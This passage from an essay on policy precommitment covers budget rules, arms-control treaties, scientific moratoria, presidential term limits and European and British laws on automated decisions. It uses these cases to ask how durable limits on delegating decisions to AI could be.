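Cook's case could also weaken the central bank even if she stays. The other governors have seen what she went through over old mortgage papers while the president was pressing for lower interest rates. If one of them now votes for a rate cut they would otherwise have opposed, the minutes will give some economic reason for it. This is the erosion in practice that Roberts worried about, and it is unlikely to show up in a court case or an index of central bank laws.

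### Do budget rules restrain governments?

More than a hundred countries have adopted numerical limits on deficits, debt or public spending, most of them since 1990. As in monetary policy, governments are tempted to favor the short term, because voters enjoy spending and tax cuts now, while much of the bill arrives after the next election.

*Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combines the results of 30 studies. On the whole, countries and regions with budget rules ran smaller deficits, but the effect was weaker in studies that dealt with selection, the problem Posen raised about central banks. A thrifty electorate may both demand a budget rule and vote for governments that would have balanced the budget without one. In that case, comparing countries with and without rules overstates the rule's effect.

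A change in Italian law made it easier to separate the effect of a budget rule from the thriftiness of the towns subject to it. Italy's central government limited town budgets in 1999, then exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants in 2001. A town of 4,900 people is unlikely to be thriftier than one of 5,100, so a difference between their budgets that appears after 2001 probably comes from the rule. *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, 2016) found that the exempted towns ran larger deficits and collected less tax. The difference was greater where the mayor could stand for re-election, as one would expect if the rule was restraining mayors who were tempted to run deficits to win votes.

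The Italian towns had a national government that could punish a breach, while American states let us compare different kinds of enforcer. Nearly all states must balance their budgets in some sense, but *Balanced-Budget Rules and Public Deficits* (Bohn and Inman, 1996) found that the effect depended on the details. Rules that applied to the actual year-end balance worked, while rules that applied only to the planned budget did little. Rules also worked better where voters elected the state's supreme court than where politicians appointed it, perhaps because a governor has less to fear from judges he or she has chosen.

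### France and Germany in 2003

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact had no such enforcer. Countries that were about to share a currency agreed in 1997 to keep deficits below 3% of national output, because one government's borrowing could harm the others. Germany had insisted on the pact and on fines of up to 0.5% of output. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would report breaches, but imposing a fine required a vote by the member states' finance ministers.

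In 2003 France and Germany were both heading for deficits of about 4%, their second year in a row over the limit. The Commission recommended the next step towards sanctions. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. On 25 November the ministers declined to follow the recommendation and put both procedures on hold, with Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain voting against. Portugal, which had broken the limit two years earlier, had cut its deficit under pressure from the same procedure.

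The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled their decision to put the cases on hold, because the treaty did not provide for the procedure they had used. But it accepted that nobody could force the ministers to adopt sanctions. The following March, after the pact had already failed in practice, governments rewrote it with more exceptions and longer deadlines. Later enforcement was not much stricter. Asked in 2016 why France kept receiving leeway, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, answered "because it is France". The same year, Spain and Portugal missed their targets and the EU set their fines at zero.

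Even an unenforced limit may have some effect. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, compared the deficits that EU countries ran with an estimate of what they would have run without the 3% limit. Very large deficits became rarer, but so did surpluses, and more countries ended up close to 3%. The limit seems to have become a target as well as a ceiling. Similarly, if a law required people to decide at least a tenth of benefit claims, an office where people had been deciding half of them could drop closer to a tenth.

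Governments could also meet the limit by changing the figures. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be over 12% of output. Its predecessor had reported less than 4%, and the final figure was above 15%. A single published number makes breaches easy to see only if an independent body compiles it.

### The German and Swiss debt brakes

Germany wrote a stricter limit into its constitution in 2009. Under its debt brake, the federal government may borrow no more than 0.35% of output a year, apart from an allowance for recessions. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency, but changing it requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Public debt fell from above 80% of output in 2010 to below 60% in 2019, helped by steady growth and very low interest rates.

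Parliament first suspended the rule in 2020, because of the pandemic, and renewed the suspension for the next two years. The government then tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled this unconstitutional, because the link to the emergency was too weak and borrowing approved for one year could not be saved for later years. The ruling left a gap in the budget, and a year later the governing coalition collapsed in a dispute over how to fill it.

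Friedrich Merz won the election of February 2025 after campaigning largely in defence of the debt brake. Within weeks his party agreed to loosen it. Two parties that might have blocked the change were about to hold over a third of the seats in the new parliament, so Merz put it to a vote in the outgoing parliament. On 18 March its members approved the amendment by 513 votes to 207, with 489 needed. It exempts most defence spending above 1% of output from the limit, creates a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate, and also lets the states borrow a little.

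Only part of Germany's amendment looks like giving in to temptation. The defence exemption responded to a real change in circumstances, since Russia was at war in Ukraine and Washington had begun to cast doubt on its support for Europe. The infrastructure fund looks more like time inconsistency. Governments under the debt brake had put off repairs for years because deferred repairs do not count as debt, and by 2025 borrowing to pay for them had become the sensible choice. A limit that exempted public investment might have needed less amendment. The supermajority requirement did at least force politicians to change the rule openly, whereas the ministers of 2003 never had to seek a repeal.

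Switzerland's debt brake is older and has lasted better. About 85% of voters approved it in 2001, and it took effect in 2003. It sets a ceiling on federal spending each year:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend output / expected output)

If revenue is 80 billion francs and the economy is 2% below its trend, the ceiling is about 81.6 billion, so the government may run a small deficit. In a boom, the ceiling falls below revenue and the government must run a surplus. Officials record any overspending in a separate account, and later budgets must offset it. Parliament can approve extraordinary spending if a majority of all members of both chambers agree, but it must normally offset that spending within six years.

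Swiss federal debt fell from 124 billion francs in 2003 to 97 billion in 2019. In *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, Pfeil and Feld compared Switzerland with a weighted combination of similar countries and concluded that the debt brake had improved its budget balance. They could not fully separate the effect of the rule from the preferences of the 85% who voted for it. The pandemic cost the government some 30 billion francs, and parliament extended the deadline for offsetting this to 2035, a modest formal weakening of the rule. In 2024 some members of parliament proposed a fund of 15 billion francs for the army and Ukraine that would sit outside the limit. The upper house rejected it, and the Swiss kept to the rule despite facing much the same argument about Russia as the Germans did.

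### What separated the survivors from the failures

| Commitment | Who could punish a breach | Who lost from a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure of Federal Reserve governors | Judges, senators, investors | Lenders and savers, at once | Held so far |
| Tenure of FTC commissioners | Judges, until they overruled the precedent | Consumers, mostly without knowing | Broken |
| Independence of Turkey's central bank | Investors only | Savers and wage earners | Broken |
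| EU deficit limit in 2003 | Other countries' finance ministers | Countries that had complied | Broken |
| German debt brake | The Constitutional Court | Future taxpayers | Enforced, then loosened by amendment |
| Swiss debt brake | Voters, who must approve constitutional changes | Taxpayers | Held, with one extension |

A visible measure of whether a commitment is being kept seems necessary but far from sufficient. Everyone could see the French deficit and the Turkish dismissals of central bank governors, but that did not prevent them. The table includes no commitments without such a measure, partly because their failures leave little to record, as the repeated early resignations of Argentina's central bank governors suggest.

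Who enforced the rule made more difference. The finance ministers of 2003 were judging a breach that they might soon want to commit themselves, and Erdoğan had taken control of appointing the central bank governor. No Swiss court can strike down the federal budget, but politicians cannot remove the debt brake without the approval of voters, who put it in place. The FTC's commissioners did have an outside enforcer, the Supreme Court, but they lost their protection when judges chosen by presidents over several decades overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. This is the old problem of who enforces the enforcer, and it supports McCallum's point that delegation moves the temptation without removing it.

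People who lose when a rule is broken help enforce it only if they notice the loss and can act on it. Turkish savers noticed, but they could do little before the next election. Lenders to the US government can act within minutes. Future German taxpayers could not act at all, and German voters in 2025 had urgent reasons to borrow.

Six cases picked by someone who already knows how they ended cannot establish a pattern. The Italian and American comparisons support the point about enforcers better than the table does, and Posen's work similarly supports the point about organised losers. All of this evidence concerns money. Statisticians publish inflation every month and deficits every year, but no office publishes how much of a tax agency's judgment has moved to software. The people who lose from premature delegation may also be hard to organise, since a patient whose scan an AI system misread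 will seldom find out. Radiologists would notice if a hospital stopped consulting them, and they have professional bodies to complain through, but they also have incomes to protect, which makes their warnings easy to dismiss.

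## Treaties, research moratoria and presidential term limits

Few commitments outside economics can be judged by a monthly statistic. Yet governments have renounced whole classes of weapons, scientists have postponed experiments they wanted to do, and popular presidents have left office because of term limits. These commitments resemble a limit on AI more closely than an inflation target does, because each forbids a particular tool or act that somebody may later want badly. Four things probably affect whether such a commitment lasts: how much the party that made it values what it gave up, how easily others can detect a breach, what rivals are doing, and what the party would lose by withdrawing.

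### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Its members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they must declare any stocks and destroy them under inspection. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and also visit civilian factories, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. A member that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The accused member cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's council can stop the visit. In the convention's first 25 years no government demanded one, perhaps because a search that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser.

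Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them. Russia destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States did so on 7 July 2023, when the OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stocks remained. Disposal took the United States more than 30 years and cost tens of billions of dollars, but the country lost little military capability by giving up the weapons. An editorial from the US government's broadcaster, VOA, called the stockpile "obsolete". It was obsolete for a country with nuclear weapons and guided missiles, because gas drifts with the wind and soldiers in masks can fight through it.

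Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had more use for gas because he was fighting a civil war and the civilians in rebel suburbs had no masks. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Syria, which had not yet joined the convention, did so within weeks to avoid American air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the government responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The OPCW later blamed it for a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018.

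Detection was slow but worked, while punishment mostly failed. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end the joint investigation in November 2017. The OPCW's members responded by letting the organization name culprits on its own, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's vote. The United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian targets. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW to look for whatever he had hidden.

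Even these inspections seem better than none. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, then built a vast secret germ-weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's scale only from defectors, beginning in 1989. The Chemical Weapons Convention has also kept its members, although any of them may leave on 90 days' notice by declaring that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) reports that only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside the convention in 2023.

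### Landmines, and a reason to leave early

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa and promised never to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. A small army facing a large one has more to lose from that promise than a superpower has from giving up gas. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. Finland finished destroying its million mines in August 2015, and Poland finished destroying a slightly larger stock the following April, according to a statement on the UN's news site ReliefWeb.

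On 18 March 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty because of growing threats to the NATO countries that border Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister followed in April. Under the treaty, a member can leave six months after giving notice and a full explanation, but a member in an armed conflict when the six months end stays bound until the conflict is over (treaty text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine-action service). The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland's exit took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

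The wartime clause presumably exists to hold armies to the ban when they are most tempted to break it. But it also gives any country that expects a war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. If Finland had waited until Russia attacked, it would have been too late to leave lawfully. A limit on AI with no exit during a crisis could have the same effect. A government that feared a crisis might repeal the limit beforehand, but it might have kept a limit with a narrow escape clause.

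Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the members, at their annual meeting that December, declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to engage further. They also expressed "regret" at the five departures, a word that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered too weak. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again. The United States had never joined the treaty but had mostly behaved as though it had. It dropped its own restrictions in December 2025, when the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed geographic limits on where American forces may lay mines.

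ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the treaty still binds 162 countries and that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. The rise in casualties, to 6,929 in 2025, came largely from Myanmar's civil war and from Syrians returning home, not from the withdrawals. Most of the remaining members have no pressing use for mines, so their commitment is largely untested. Of the members that border Russia and fear an attack from it, only Norway has neither left nor claimed a suspension. Its foreign minister argued that abandoning the ban would make it easier for others to use mines again.

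Whether the five countries gave in to panic depends on how useful mines are to them. According to the statement on ReliefWeb, any military advantage is marginal and the harm to civilians will far outweigh it. The ministers disagreed, and they had watched Russia use mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Rivalry explains their choice better than panic does, since they faced an enemy that the treaty had never bound.

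### The end of New START

New START took effect in 2011 and bound both main rivals, the United States and Russia. It limited each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged data every six months. They could extend the treaty only once, for at most five years, and did so in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026, without either government having to take the blame for withdrawing.

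By then the treaty had stopped working in practice. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two sides last exchanged data in September 2022, and Russia suspended its participation the following February but promised to respect the limits. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes an American assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Nobody could confirm or rule this out without inspectors.

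Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, explained why the day after the treaty expired, saying that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. China has more than 600 warheads and is quickly building more. It refuses to negotiate until Russia, with roughly 4,600, and the United States, with roughly 3,700, make cuts.

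The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but negotiations on a new treaty had not begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Russia says it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does. This informal restraint has not been tested much yet, because adding missiles and submarines takes years. Loading spare warheads onto existing missiles would be quicker. DiNanno has pointed out that the United States could do that, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia might do it faster.

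In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers. At the last count the United States had 659 and Russia 540, and Lewis estimates that China has about 490, so none of them would have to make cuts. The pledge would need no inspectors because satellites can count missiles and bombers. They cannot show how many warheads each missile carries, however, and Lewis accepts that his limit would not stop China from catching up in warheads.

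Delegation to AI resembles the warheads more than the missiles because it is hard to observe. A drone looks the same from above whether an officer or its software chooses the target, which complicates negotiations over limits on autonomous weapons. The treaty's end also suggests that an agreement between the two leading AI powers, or the two leading companies, would be in danger as soon as a third began to catch up.

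### Limits that scientists set on their own research

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that age a line called the primitive streak appears, and soon the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made it a crime in 1990 to exceed the limit, and about a dozen countries adopted similar rules. For decades the limit was easy to obey, because embryos in a dish died after little more than a week.

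In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, then stopped because of the 14-day limit. Many embryologists most wanted to see the following two weeks, when organs start to form. Five years later, in May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a researchers' organization whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took longer experiments off its list of forbidden research. It advised review boards to consider them case by case, after public discussion and where the law allows. The limit remained in British law, because changing it would have required an act of Parliament.

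This could be giving in to temptation or a sensible response to evidence. Embryologists had learned that longer experiments were feasible and might help explain miscarriages, but nothing new about the moral status of an embryo, which was the reason for the limit. Warnock's committee had not specified what would justify a longer period, so there was no agreed test to apply in 2021.

Laboratories have also found a way around the limit. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team in Israel used stem cells, without sperm or egg, to grow structures that resembled a 14-day-old embryo. Many embryo laws did not clearly cover these structures. A law that limits "automated decisions" could similarly fail to cover software that "recommends".

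Scientists had even less power to enforce their norm against heritable genome editing, which alters an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. An international summit in December 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The medical benefit was slight, because doctors already had safer ways to protect the girls from infection, but being first mattered a great deal to He. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none alerted the public.

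Scientists almost everywhere condemned He Jiankui, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Nobody outside his project has publicly repeated the experiment. That is some evidence of deterrence, but He made his work public because he wanted the credit, and a clinic that wanted only its clients' money would keep quiet. The temptation is also growing. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study how to make heritable editing safe.

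The limits on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, came with a plan for loosening them. In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that might create a dangerous microbe, and nearly everyone did. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with graded precautions. They required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier, and ruled out a few experiments altogether. They expected their estimates of the risk to change and called for regular reassessment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

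In one test of this fear, researchers then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments. The NIH could also punish people who went ahead without permission. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

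Asilomar is probably the closest historical model for a limit on AI that ends when evidence meets a standard. But the people judging the risk wanted to do the experiments, and companies were already hoping to sell insulin from modified bacteria. It helped that the tests were public, that experiments on mice could answer the main question in a few months, and that half a century has passed without the feared epidemic. Finding out whether a ministry could take back authority from an AI system might take years, and people might learn the answer only when they tried.

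### Presidents who try to stay

Both a president's temptation to outstay a term limit and the breach itself are easy to see. Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, describe term limits as precommitments against keeping a popular leader. They think that a term limit is probably easier to enforce because it is clear.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied every country that had a presidential term limit at any time since 2000, except a few very small or unusual ones. Up to August 2018, they found 234 cases, in 106 countries, of a president reaching the end of their last permitted term. They counted 60 attempts to get around the limit, 40 of which succeeded.

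| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution. Most had first won office in democratic elections, and they used lawful or arguably lawful procedures. Using a controlled successor erodes the term limit in practice, because the president leaves office on time but goes on governing. Vladimir Putin did this through Dmitry Medvedev from 2008 to 2012. The strategy often fails because the successor gains real power. In Ecuador, Lenín Moreno turned against Rafael Correa, who had picked him, and backed a 2018 referendum that restored the term limit.

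Popular resistance stopped 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Burkina Faso in 2014, tens of thousands of people protested against a longer term for Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years. Some burned down the parliament, and the army forced him out. Paraguay's Horacio Cartes dropped his amendment in 2017 after protesters set fire to part of the Congress building and the Catholic Church opposed him. In Malawi, an amendment to abolish term limits fell three votes short in 2002. Another, which would have allowed one extra term, then failed as churches, donor countries and businesspeople turned against it. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party blocked the change.

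National courts stopped only one attempt to evade term limits. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down a referendum on a third term for the very popular Álvaro Uribe, and he stepped down. Courts helped the president far more often, playing some part in 30% of the successful evasions. A demanding amendment procedure was not a reliable barrier either. Rwanda requires three quarters of each chamber of parliament and a majority of voters to change its presidential term limit, and Paul Kagame's supporters easily met both requirements.

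Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents of a president who wants to stay past the term limit should rely more on broad popular movements and less on courts. A constitutional amendment gives such a movement a bill to oppose and a date to organize around, but a change in office procedure, such as how carefully a judge must read software's advice, is unlikely to provoke mass protest.

Ginsburg and colleagues found that leaders in established democracies obey term limits remarkably often. Versteeg and colleagues estimate that, outside the strongest democracies, about half of presidents tried to stay in office past their limits. The same constitutional limit can therefore be weaker in one country than in another. These counts cannot distinguish presidents who left on time because they thought they would fail if they tried to stay from those who were glad to go.

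Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return after a term out of office, because they give up less by obeying it. By the same logic, an AI company might accept a two-year pause on a product more readily than a permanent ban. But Russia had this kind of limit when Putin spent four years as prime minister and then returned to the presidency.

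### Value, detection, rivals and exit

| Renounced | Value to the user | Ease of detection | Rivals | Cost of exit or breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Low for great powers, high for Assad | Good for declared stocks, slow for hidden ones | Nearly all joined | Loss of reputation, sometimes air strikes |
| Landmines | High near Russia, low for most others | Fairly easy once an army lays them | Russia never joined | Six months' notice, then regret from other members |
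| Nuclear forces above New START's limits | High | Easy for missiles, hard for warheads | China outside and growing | None once the treaty expired |
| Embryos beyond 14 days | None before 2016, then considerable | Hard until publication | Few laboratories able to do it | Prison in some countries |
| Heritable genome editing | Slight for patients, high for a pioneer | Hard until someone talks | Few open competitors | Prison and disgrace |
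| Riskier recombinant DNA work | High | Moderate, through grant reviews | Most depended on the same funder | Loss of grants |
| Another presidential term | Very high | Immediate | Domestic opponents | Protest, sometimes overthrow |

The outcomes most closely match how much users valued what they agreed to give up. Great powers gave up poison gas that they hardly needed, and most members of the Mine Ban Treaty have no enemy at the border. Governments and presidents often found a way out of commitments that restricted something they valued highly. This suggests that commitments may hold mainly when they are hardly needed. The embryologists of 2016, the biologists of the 1970s and Uribe are exceptions, since they gave up something they wanted. Each answered to a court or funder at home that could stop or punish them, while no treaty partner could do that to Russia or the United States.

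Presidents have got around term limits even though breaches are easy to detect, but the breaches that lasted longest were hidden, such as the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Legal notice periods seem to explain very little about which treaties countries leave. A country can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention in half the time it takes to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, yet none has left the Convention. The reaction a government expects probably matters more, and the Baltic states could expect sympathy from their allies when they left the Mine Ban Treaty.

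Delegating decisions to AI looks difficult to restrict by treaty on all four counts. The speed and savings are valuable, outsiders can rarely see who really decided, and many rivals are under no restriction. Withdrawal may also be harder to reverse. Poland could rejoin the Mine Ban Treaty and destroy its new mines, as it did the old ones, but a government that dropped its limit on AI and dismissed the people who used to decide might have no quick way to restore it.

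People remember these treaties and moratoria because they were triumphs or scandals, and a different set of examples could support almost any conclusion. In the 1930s the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety. A German submarine torpedoed a passenger liner on the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A list of rules like this one would make precommitment look hopeless. No country appears to have broken the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, but no government seems to have wanted to put them there.

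The term-limit study largely avoids this problem because it began with every expiring term and then recorded what each president did. No government keeps the equivalent list for AI, which would include every occasion when an agency could have replaced a required human decision with software, including the many when it did not.

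## Laws that reserve decisions for people

Several governments have laws about when software may replace a person's decision, though nobody counts how often it could have done so. In most of these laws, how much work the person has to do depends largely on a single word or phrase, such as "solely", "primarily" or "meaningful".

### Europe's ban on solely automated decisions

In 1978 France forbade its courts to base a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile. The European Union wrote the idea into law in 1995, and it is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

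Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are software automatically refusing an online loan application and recruitment with no human involvement. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is automated on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can still insist that a human step in, give their side and contest the result. National data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can also go to court.

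The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could have an employee click "approve" at the end of the process and then argue that a person had decided. European regulators anticipated this in guidance they completed in 2018. They said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count. But the guidance does not bind judges, and the GDPR does not define "solely" or "decision".

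The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), first interpreted these words in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned a German woman who could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what it knew and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

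The CJEU held that producing a credit score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, nobody would owe the applicant a useful explanation, since the credit agency SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges also called Article 22 of the GDPR a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

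This reading is close to the definition of delegation used here, under which a system has the decision if the responsible person rarely changes the result. It also makes the law depend on a statistic. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. The judgment did not set a threshold, so nobody knows whether a bank that departs from the score in one case out of ten is legally safe. Applicants will seldom have the figures to argue the point. The judgment also did not end credit scoring in Germany. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

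Eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to decisions much like dismissals. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown the reviews to be much more than a symbolic act, and so treated the decisions as automated.

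### Britain rewrites the same article

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but could then change it on its own. In 2021 a government task force recommended deleting the article. Two bills that would have relaxed it failed to pass under Conservative governments, and a Labour government then relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025.

Since 5 February 2026, British organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three old exceptions. The new Article 22C instead requires them to tell the person about the decision, let that person comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene on request. Something like the old prohibition remains only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about a person's health or ethnicity.

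Britain's safeguards now apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. This is a better test than the old one, because having a manager click without reading should not be enough to avoid the safeguards. But the protection itself is weaker. Under the EU's rule, an organisation must justify automating a decision at all, whereas under the British rule it may automate and then has to deal with complaints. Someone whom a system wrongly refuses has to notice, understand what happened and object, which most people probably won't do.

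The Act also lets ministers specify, by regulation, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. Both houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, but they normally cannot amend them and very rarely reject them. A later government could therefore declare a 30-second check meaningful without changing the wording of the Act. That would fall between formal erosion and erosion in practice.

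Ministers defended the change by arguing that the old rule was confusing and discouraged useful automation. They may have been right about both, but the Act does not require evidence that a system meets any standard of accuracy before it takes over a decision.

The European Commission also tried to loosen Article 22 in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could make the decision, which would have largely removed the requirement that the automated decision be "necessary". The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise draft left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus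 negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed a common position on the whole package in October 2026. They must now negotiate it with the European Parliament, and for now the wording of Article 22 is the same as in 2018.

### A duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a state benefit or asylum, and some that police and courts use. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. National authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

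Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what the overseer is able to do, and does not generally require a person to make or approve each decision. A benefits office that let software refuse claims might comply with Article 14 as long as a trained official was watching and could step in, though it might still break Article 22 of the GDPR. The one exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies if this requirement would be disproportionate. McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody has told companies exactly how to provide the oversight or who should do it.

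The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the law firm VdA. European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* says the December 2027 date covers systems used in employment. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the regulation as the first formal set of amendments since the Act was adopted.

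The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards and other support companies needed to comply were not ready (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). That is a reasonable excuse, and it also fits Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency. Once the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, a company that spent heavily to be ready by August risked wasting its money. The fewer companies were ready, the harder it became to insist on the date, and the same could happen in 2027.

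The sixteen-month delay may also have a lasting effect. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2030 to comply. The delay will therefore probably leave more private employers and lenders using software that Article 14 never covers.

### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

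California's SB 947 adds a second trigger to cover some decisions that "solely" leaves out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. Its author's office called it the first law of its kind in the United States (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026)). It applies to both public and private employers, and it covers statistical scoring as well as AI, but the human-review rule covers only discipline and dismissal. This law does not stop an employer from letting software alone decide whom to hire or promote.

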